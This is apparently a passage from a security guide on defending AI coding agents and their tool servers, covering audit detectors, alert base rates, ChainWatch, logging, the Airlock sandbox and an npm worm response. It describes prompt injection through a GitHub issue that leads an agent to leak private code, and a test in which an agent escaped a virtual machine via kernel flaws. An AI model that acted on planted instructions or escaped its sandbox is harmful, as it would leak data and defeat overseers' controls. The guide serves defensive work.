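ACE ran its sensor inside the same container as the agent, so it did not test an independent audit. It assumed that nobody had tampered with the sensor, but acknowledges that a malicious agent might be able to interfere with `strace`. The results support collecting kernel-level evidence, but do not show that this evidence would survive an attack on the collector.

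The study also did not cover agents inside desktop applications or code editors. A container gives the sensor a clear boundary because every process inside belongs to one session. On a developer's laptop, the sensor would have to separate the agent's commands from the developer's own.

A detector can also perform worse when the agent software changes. King and colleagues tested four detectors on another 592 sessions, using the model Devstral 2 and a different agent application. Three scored above 0.84, but TabPFN fell to 0.662 because it had relied on the number of temporary files, which Claude Code always creates and the other application often did not. A company should therefore retest its detector when it adopts a new agent.

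### Why most alerts can be false

Successful attacks made up about 37% of the sessions that King and colleagues scored. They should be much rarer in a real company, so a larger share of alerts would be false alarms if error rates stayed the same.

Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 sessions are bad. A detector catches 90% of bad sessions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others:

```
Real alerts  = 0.90 × 10    = 9
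False alerts = 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100
Share real   = 9 / 109      ≈ 8%
```

About 11 of every 12 alerts would be false. If attacks were as common as they are in ACE, about 98% of the same detector's alerts would be real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the company's alerts to be real.

A second check can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the company also reconciles its call records, which flags 80% of bad sessions and 2% of harmless ones. If the two checks err independently, both would flag about 7 bad sessions and 2 harmless ones. Nearly 80% of the sessions flagged by both would then be bad, but if the company investigated only those, it would miss about 3 of the 10 bad sessions instead of 1. It could investigate them first and review the other alerts when time allows.

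### Attacks spread over several calls

Some attacks consist of calls that each look harmless. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who plants instructions in a public GitHub issue. The agent lists the available repositories, opens the issue, reads a private file and creates a public pull request containing the file. A developer might have a good reason for any one of these calls, but the sequence leaks private code.

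ChainWatch is a proposed proxy between the client and its tool servers that would look for such sequences. It divides an attack into six stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, spread to other systems, and exfiltration. It converts each call into 20 numbers describing, for example, whether the call reads or writes data and how sensitive its arguments are. It then estimates the most likely stage with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers a sequence of hidden states (the attack stages) from observable events (the tool calls).

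Five rules examine the latest ten calls. One blocks a network call that carries data from a sensitive read within the previous five calls. This rule would stop the pull request in the GitHub example. Another blocks configuration changes late in a suspected attack. The other three warn a person about patterns such as a sudden jump between stages.

Nobody has yet measured how well this works. Narayan and colleagues describe ChainWatch as a design specification and trace five attacks through it by hand. They have not estimated the model's probabilities from real sessions, and they expect that one rule could raise false alarms when ordinary work involves several services.

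ChainWatch also trusts the host and client. A coding agent would often read the private file with its built-in file tool, so the proxy would receive the pull request without the suspicious read before it. A kernel-level trace could supply the missing read. An attacker who knew about the ten-call window could also put harmless calls between the harmful ones.

### What to log and who may read it

The NSA lists poor or missing audit logs among its security concerns about MCP. The protocol gives only basic guidance on logging and leaves the rest to developers. As a result, many implementations keep no log or record only minimal operational data. The agency recommends logging every use of a tool or model, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. It also recommends that companies send these records to their existing security monitoring systems,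 where analysts can compare them with other events. MCP-aware security proxies are still at an early stage, and the agency advises caution in using them, especially with sensitive data.

Other guidance calls for more detailed logs. The Coalition for Secure AI wants hosts, clients and servers to log the prompt that led to each call. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* also calls for logging the full response from each tool. These details help an investigator understand why an agent acted, but they can include source code, customer names and passwords. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is itself a valuable target for attackers.

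Employees may object too. Poh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,976 people about the inspection of encrypted traffic, in which 75.8% worried about hackers stealing their private information or identity, and 83.2% wanted to be notified or asked for consent first.

A company can reduce the loss of privacy by deleting contents sooner than basic details. For the login bug, the long-term record might contain the developer's identity, the time, the tool, the ticket number and hashes of the arguments and result. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but not to recover the text if no copy remains. Someone could still guess a short value, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility and looking for a match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

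The full prompts and results can go into separate encrypted storage, with a short retention period and few authorised readers. The gateway can first remove known types of secrets and record what it removed, though it will miss some. Kodathala's gateway lets an administrator erase a person's encrypted data without deleting the log entry. The hash chain remains valid after the erasure only if it covers a hash of the data instead of the data itself.

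### Testing the audit

An administrator can test these records with a spare laptop and a test account for the ticket system:

- Send one call with a distinctive argument through the gateway. The host, gateway and ticket system should all record it with the same identifier.
- Delete the entry from the host's log. The next comparison should report the missing call.
- Call the ticket system directly with a test token. The system should refuse the call, or the comparison should flag it.
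- Have the agent read a decoy file with its built-in tool. The kernel-level trace should record the read even though the gateway does not.
- Disconnect the collector. The security team should get an alert, because missing records can otherwise look like a quiet day.
- On a copy of the gateway's log, change an old entry and recalculate every later hash. The result should no longer match the hash stored elsewhere.

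## Combining the defences and responding to a compromised host

An independent audit can reveal that someone is using a stolen token, but another defence has to limit what the thief can do with it. Scanning and the four host defences each work against only some attackers, so a company has to choose a combination that covers the threats it faces.

### Which defence works against which threat

In the table below, a defence prevents an attack if it can stop the attack before any harm is done. It limits an attack if it reduces what the attacker can reach, and reveals one if it gives people outside the host evidence of the attack. Each mark applies to a well-configured defence and is not a guarantee. A hostile hypervisor is one that an attacker, possibly the cloud operator, uses against the virtual machine running the agent.

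| Threat | Scanning | Hardening | Sandbox | Attestation | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misled agent | Limits: removes poisoned tool descriptions, but not instructions in files or web pages | Limits: leaves fewer keys to steal and protects the agent's settings | Limits: the agent can damage only what it can reach | No effect: the software is genuine | Reveals: outside services record the agent's requests |
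| Malicious local tool server | Prevents, if the scanner recognises it before anyone runs it | Limits: blocks unlisted servers and keeps others out of the developer's files | Limits, if the server runs inside the sandbox | No effect: a genuine host can run a bad server | Reveals: network traffic, but not calls that stay on the laptop |
| Altered host | No effect: the tool servers may all be sound | Prevents many changes to settings and software | Limits, if it encloses the whole application; an altered application can skip a sandbox it starts itself | Reveals: a measurement changes, and the credential service can refuse a token | Reveals: the host's log and outside records disagree |
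| Controlled machine | No effect: the attacker can ignore or fake the result | Limits: leaves fewer keys on the disk | No effect: the attacker is outside it | Reveals: changes to measured software, but not an attack on a running program | Reveals: records on other machines survive |
| Hostile hypervisor | No effect: the attack is below the agent's software | No effect: the hypervisor can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory | No effect: it restricts the agent, not the hypervisor | Prevents memory theft, if the agent runs in a TEE and the customer checks it first | Reveals: misuse of outside services, but not silent copying |

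Scanning helps only in the first two rows, because the other attackers do not need a bad tool server. Attestation does nothing about a misled agent. An audit helps somewhat in every row, but someone still has to notice the evidence and act on it.

For each attack, *MCP-DPT* names the layer that should stop it first and a fallback layer. In a rug pull, for example, the marketplace's check comes too early, so the host has to catch the change at runtime. A company can use the table in the same way by choosing from each row one defence that prevents or limits the threat and another that reveals it.

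### When one flaw defeats several defences

Two defences are worth little more than one if the same flaw defeats both. Suppose an agent runs in a Docker container on a Linux machine. A supervisor on the same machine holds the agent's credentials and enforces its network rules, and the agent's log is kept in a protected folder outside the container. All three defences depend on the Linux kernel, which confines the container, keeps the agent out of the supervisor's memory and enforces the permissions on the log folder. An attacker who takes over the kernel from inside the container can escape, steal the credentials and edit the log.

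Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating each of three defences. If the chances were independent, the attacker would defeat all three in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attempts. But if there is a 2% chance that the attacker has a working kernel exploit that defeats all three, the figure is at least 2%, or 20 times as high.

A virtual machine adds a second kernel but still relies on the host's kernel and the software that simulates its hardware. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a researcher asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of an ordinary virtual machine and read a file on the host. The researcher counts three escapes, although the first attempt crashed the host before it succeeded.

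That attempt used a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel. After the researcher installed the available updates, the agent used flaws that the Linux distribution had not yet fixed. The researcher then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, and the agent found several previously unknown flaws. Its final attack combined weaknesses in the host's kernel, the virtual machine software and a networking library that the researcher had not known the machine used.

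The test used one machine with an older Linux distribution and some processor protections switched off, and the agent was explicitly told to escape. It therefore does not show how often a misled coding agent would escape, but it does show that capable agents can exploit the software that a sandbox shares with its host. The agent also tried to escape from Firecracker, which exposes much less of that software. The agent crashed the machine but did not escape, though the researcher thinks it might have with more time.

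Trail of Bits recommends a distribution that ships fixes quickly, minimal access for the agent, active monitoring and a fresh environment for each use. These measures make an escape harder or less useful, but the supervisor and log also need to be somewhere an escaped agent cannot control.

A company can find shared failures by listing the kernel, administrator accounts and signing keys that each defence depends on. If two defences depend on the same item, one theft or flaw may defeat both. For example, a gateway on its own server has a separate kernel from the laptops, but if administrators use the same password for the gateway and the laptops, a thief who steals it can control both.

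### Airlock

In November 2026, Abdollahi and colleagues published Airlock, which is designed to keep file and network rules in force even after an agent takes over the system it runs on. It adapts OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents under such rules. OpenShell normally puts the agent and its supervisor in separate containers, which share a kernel. Moving both into one protected virtual machine would shield them from the host, but an agent that took over the virtual machine would also control its supervisor.

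Airlock therefore uses two virtual machines, each in its own TEE. The agent and its tools run in the first, and the supervisor runs in the second. When the agent tries to contact the ticket system, the request goes through four steps:

1. A small program in the agent's virtual machine intercepts the request and passes it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the user's policy.
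3. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor replaces the agent's fake credential with the real one.
4. The supervisor opens the connection through its own network interface and relays the data.

An agent that takes over its virtual machine's kernel can bypass the small program in step 1. It still has no usable network card or disk, because its only two routes to the outside, for network traffic and for files, lead to the second virtual machine. Firmware below the two machines enforces this arrangement and stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host.

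#### Threat model and remaining weaknesses

Airlock's threat model is unusually demanding. The agent may be malicious from the start and control its whole virtual machine. The host's operating system and hypervisor may also be malicious and cooperate with the agent. Airlock trusts the hardware, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine, and assumes that the user has chosen a sensible policy. It does not cover physical attacks or denial of service, and a malicious agent and host might still exchange small amounts of data through timing.

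The prototype's two virtual machines still share some weaknesses. Both run the same version of Linux, and by default the supervisor's kernel processes network data from the agent. A flaw in the kernel code that handles this data could let the agent break into the supervisor's machine, and a flaw in the firmware could compromise both machines. But the agent has far less shared code to attack than it would in an ordinary container.

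Before supplying a credential, the user's verifier can check the supervisor's software and the identity of the agent's virtual machine. The attestation evidence also shows that the two machines share a private memory area and that the agent's machine cannot share memory with the host.

#### The external log

Airlock's log records the policies in force, the agent's file operations and its network connections. The supervisor's virtual machine sends the records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but does not change or delete old ones. An attacker who takes over the supervisor can then write false entries but cannot change those already in the ledger.

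A new HTTPS connection waits until the ledger has stored its record. File operations do not wait, and the supervisor normally sends their records every two seconds. A sudden takeover could erase the records of the last few seconds of file activity, along with those of some unencrypted web requests and DNS lookups. The supervisor sends an entry every ten seconds even when there is no activity, so an investigator can tell an idle agent from a broken log.

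The log summarises repeated reads and writes to an open file, and it records that a connection took place but not what the agent sent. Each ledger entry has a size limit, so when a batch of records is too large, the ledger holds only some of them, plus a hash and a count of the rest. If an attacker deletes the local copies, an investigator can tell that records are missing but cannot recover them.

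#### What Airlock costs

| Measurement | Without Airlock | With Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal between two virtual machines and back | 38.5 microseconds, using a method that goes through the host | 9.9 microseconds |
| Socket throughput | Two programs in one virtual machine | 51–70% lower |
| Small write that must reach the disk at once | Direct access to the disk | About 2.5 times as long |
| Average agent task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds, or 95.0 with the external log |

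The signalling result compares two ways of notifying another virtual machine, so it does not mean that Airlock makes agents faster. To measure task times, the researchers ran 12 tasks six times each per setup. Airlock added only about 7% to task times because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The external log added another 4%, mainly because it delayed each new HTTPS connection by about a quarter of a second.

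These figures are approximate. The researchers had no commercial processor that supports Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, so they measured speed on a Radxa development board that imitates the missing features in software, and used an emulator to check that the design worked. They did not test how well Airlock resists an attack. Versions for AMD and Intel processors would need cooperation from those companies.

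Airlock also does not stop an agent from misusing a service that the policy permits. If an agent is allowed to close tickets, a misled agent can close all of them, and Airlock will supply the credential and record each connection. The ticket system needs its own limits to prevent this.

A company can get part of this separation with ordinary equipment by running the agent on one machine, keeping the supervisor and credentials on a second, and sending the log to a third with different administrators. A flaw in the agent's kernel then no longer gives an attacker control of the other two machines, though the agent's data is still exposed to a hostile host.

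### What to adopt first

Few companies can introduce all of these defences at once. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, recommends introducing agents in stages and giving them more autonomy only as confidence in the safeguards grows (GovTech Review, *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*). Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live data, so read-only access is a good starting point.

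The best order depends on who uses the machine and what it holds. The orders below are judgements, not the result of a controlled comparison.

| Order | Developer's laptop | Build server | Hosted agent service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardening | Sandbox | Sandbox |
| 2 | Sandbox | Hardening | Hardening |
| 3 | Scanning | Independent audit | Independent audit |
| 4 | Independent audit | Scanning | Attestation |
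| 5 | Attestation | Attestation | Scanning |

#### A developer's laptop

Hardening comes first on a laptop because the machine is full of other software and old keys. Installing fixes, protecting the agent's settings and removing long-lived keys mostly take administrators' time. Developers lose some convenience, since the agent can no longer edit its own configuration.

The sandbox comes next because it limits the damage from a misled agent wherever the malicious instructions came from. It will break some tools, and someone has to manage the exceptions. Scanning is third because it helps only with tool servers, although a developer should still scan any unfamiliar server before using it.

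An audit is harder on a laptop than elsewhere because much of the agent's work never crosses the network, and detailed monitoring can expose private data. The company can begin with the records its ticket system and code host already keep. Attestation comes last because keeping the approved values current takes work.

#### A build server

A build server compiles and tests code automatically, often unattended, and may hold the credentials for publishing software. Each job should therefore run in a new virtual machine that the server destroys afterwards. This adds some start-up time, and jobs can no longer safely share a writable cache.

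Hardening a build server mainly means limiting the credentials each job gets. A job that only runs tests should have no publishing token, and a job that publishes should get one that expires quickly. Separating these jobs takes some engineering, but it leaves a malicious package in the tests without a token to publish with.

An audit is easier on a build server than on a laptop because every process in the virtual machine belongs to one job. Build servers also tend to use the same few tool servers, so the company can scan those once and rescan them only when it approves a new version. Fixed system images make attestation easier too, but attestation does not help if an approved build runs malicious source code.

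#### A hosted agent service

For a service that runs agents for many customers, the most serious risk is a sandbox escape, because one customer's agent could reach another's data. The service needs to keep credentials outside the sandbox and give each session its own kernel, which uses extra memory. Hardening is nearly as important, since one unpatched kernel or stolen administrator password could expose many customers.

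The NSA warns that missing logs make incidents much harder to investigate, especially when several customers share a system. The service should therefore record each customer's calls separately from the start. Storing and protecting those records will be an ongoing expense.

Attestation is more practical here than on a laptop because server processors with TEEs are already available. It should move up to second if customers need protection from the service's own administrators. Scanning is last because a hosted service often connects to remote tool servers, whose code it cannot inspect. Anthropic recommends trying unfamiliar remote servers with fake data first.

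### A suspected compromise from start to finish

*Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) describes an attack that complicates the usual response. On August 4, 2026, an attacker took over the account that published keyv and cacheable, two groups of widely used npm packages. The attacker released versions that stole credentials and used stolen npm tokens to infect other packages. The worm affected more than 1,300 package versions, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026).

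The attacker also added startup commands for Claude Code and VS Code to the source repository, much as the Mini Shai-Hulud malware had done in May. A developer could therefore run the malware by opening a copy of the repository, without installing any package.

The malware installed a watcher that tested the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejected the token, the watcher ran a command that the attacker could change remotely. Investigators did not know what the command would do, but revoking the token while the machine was still infected and connected would trigger it.

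Suppose the developer who fixed the login bug hears about the worm and downloads the repository to investigate. The developer opens it in Claude Code and agrees to trust the folder. The startup command is a hook, so it runs outside the command sandbox. It copies the developer's GitHub and npm tokens and a short-lived token for the ticket system. Soon afterwards, the company's network proxy reports a connection to an unfamiliar address, and the ticket system records two requests that never passed through the gateway.

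#### Cut network access from outside

The network team blocks the laptop on the company's network equipment and configures the gateway to refuse the laptop's calls. The team does not rely on the laptop's security software, because the attacker may have changed it. The company cannot block a home internet connection or phone hotspot, so the developer also turns off the laptop's wireless connections.

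The laptop stays on because its memory may contain evidence. Cutting the connection stops further theft from the laptop and keeps the watcher from detecting that GitHub has rejected the token. Marinho therefore considers isolation a safe first step.

#### Revoke credentials

The attacker still has copies of the tokens, so the company needs to revoke them. Marinho recommends saving the evidence and removing the malware from the machine before revoking the tokens. This order is safest if the company does not know how many machines are infected, because malware on another connected laptop might be monitoring the same token.

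In this example, the security team finds that only one laptop held these tokens and confirms that it is offline, so the team can revoke them immediately. Working from a clean computer, the team first revokes the npm token to stop the worm from spreading, then the GitHub token, the ticket token and every other key that the malware could have read. Issuing new keys without revoking the old ones would leave the attacker with working copies.

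Two design choices make this step easier. Any credential that only the gateway held is still safe, so the team just has to revoke the laptop's access to it. Per-session tokens like Claude Cowork's let the company cut off just the agent.

#### Preserve records

While one person revokes credentials, another saves the records from the proxy, gateway, ticket system, code host, npm and model provider. Some of these services may delete old records automatically. Investigators also copy the laptop's memory, the malware and the watcher's files, and hash the copies so that they can detect later changes. They have to work quickly because the watcher deletes itself after 24 hours. One of its files shows when it started.

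The investigators should not open the suspect folder in an ordinary code editor or ask a coding agent to inspect it, since either could start the malware again. Text can also be dangerous if an agent reads it. When Anthropic employees discussed a working malicious prompt in the company's Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The company added a unique marker to the discussion to detect whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

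Suppose the ticket system's records show that someone used the copied token to read two tickets but changed nothing. The npm records show no unexpected releases, and the code host's records show that someone downloaded one private repository. Claude Code's transcript contains no record of this, because the theft was not a tool call. The network proxy recorded 4 megabytes leaving the laptop, but the data was encrypted. The company still has to assume that the attacker copied any secret the developer's account could read.

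#### Rebuild from a known image

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore advises rebuilding any system where the malicious packages were installed. Marinho advises the same for any machine where the malware definitely ran, because a list of known malicious files may be incomplete. In this example, the IT department erases the laptop and installs an approved system image.

The developer downloads the project again from a version the team has checked, and restores the old agent settings, hooks, skills and editor tasks only after someone has reviewed them. Anthropic also warns about malicious instructions in an agent's saved memory, which the agent can load again in each new session. Restoring the whole home folder from a backup could therefore bring the attack back.

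#### Attest before reissuing credentials

The credential service issues new tokens only after the rebuilt laptop proves which software it started. If the laptop's measurements match the approved values, the company knows it loaded the approved operating system, agent application and managed settings. A mismatch could mean that the rebuild failed or that the attacker changed the laptop's measured firmware, which reinstalling the operating system may not replace.

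The approved values also need checking. The malicious keyv release had valid signed provenance because the project's normal build system packaged source code the attacker had already changed. If a company automatically approves every validly signed release, it may add malicious software to its own approved list. Attestation also doesn't show whether the project files are clean.

#### Rescan the tool servers

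Before the developer reconnects the agent, the security team reinstalls the local tool servers and scans them on an isolated machine without real credentials. The team compares the servers' code and tool definitions with pre-incident hashes that it had stored off the laptop.

The team also checks any remote tool server that the attacker could have changed with the stolen credentials. The NSA recommends regular network scans for servers that are unauthorised, out of date or open to anyone. A server's port may change, so the team compares the new scan with earlier ones to find anything that appeared during the incident. The developer then reconnects the servers one at a time, starting with read-only access.

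Each defence answers a different question in this example:

| Defence | What it contributed | What the company would not know without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | The inventory showed which machines held the tokens, and the ticket token would soon have expired | Whether another connected laptop could trigger the watcher |
| Sandbox | It restricted the agent's own commands, but not the hook | Whether those commands could also have read the developer's keys |
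| Independent audit | Outside records showed the two ticket requests and the repository download | Whether the attacker had used the stolen tokens |
| Attestation | It showed that the rebuilt laptop had started approved software | Whether the new tokens were going to another altered host |
| Scanning | It checked the tool servers before the agent used them again | Whether a changed server could restart the attack |
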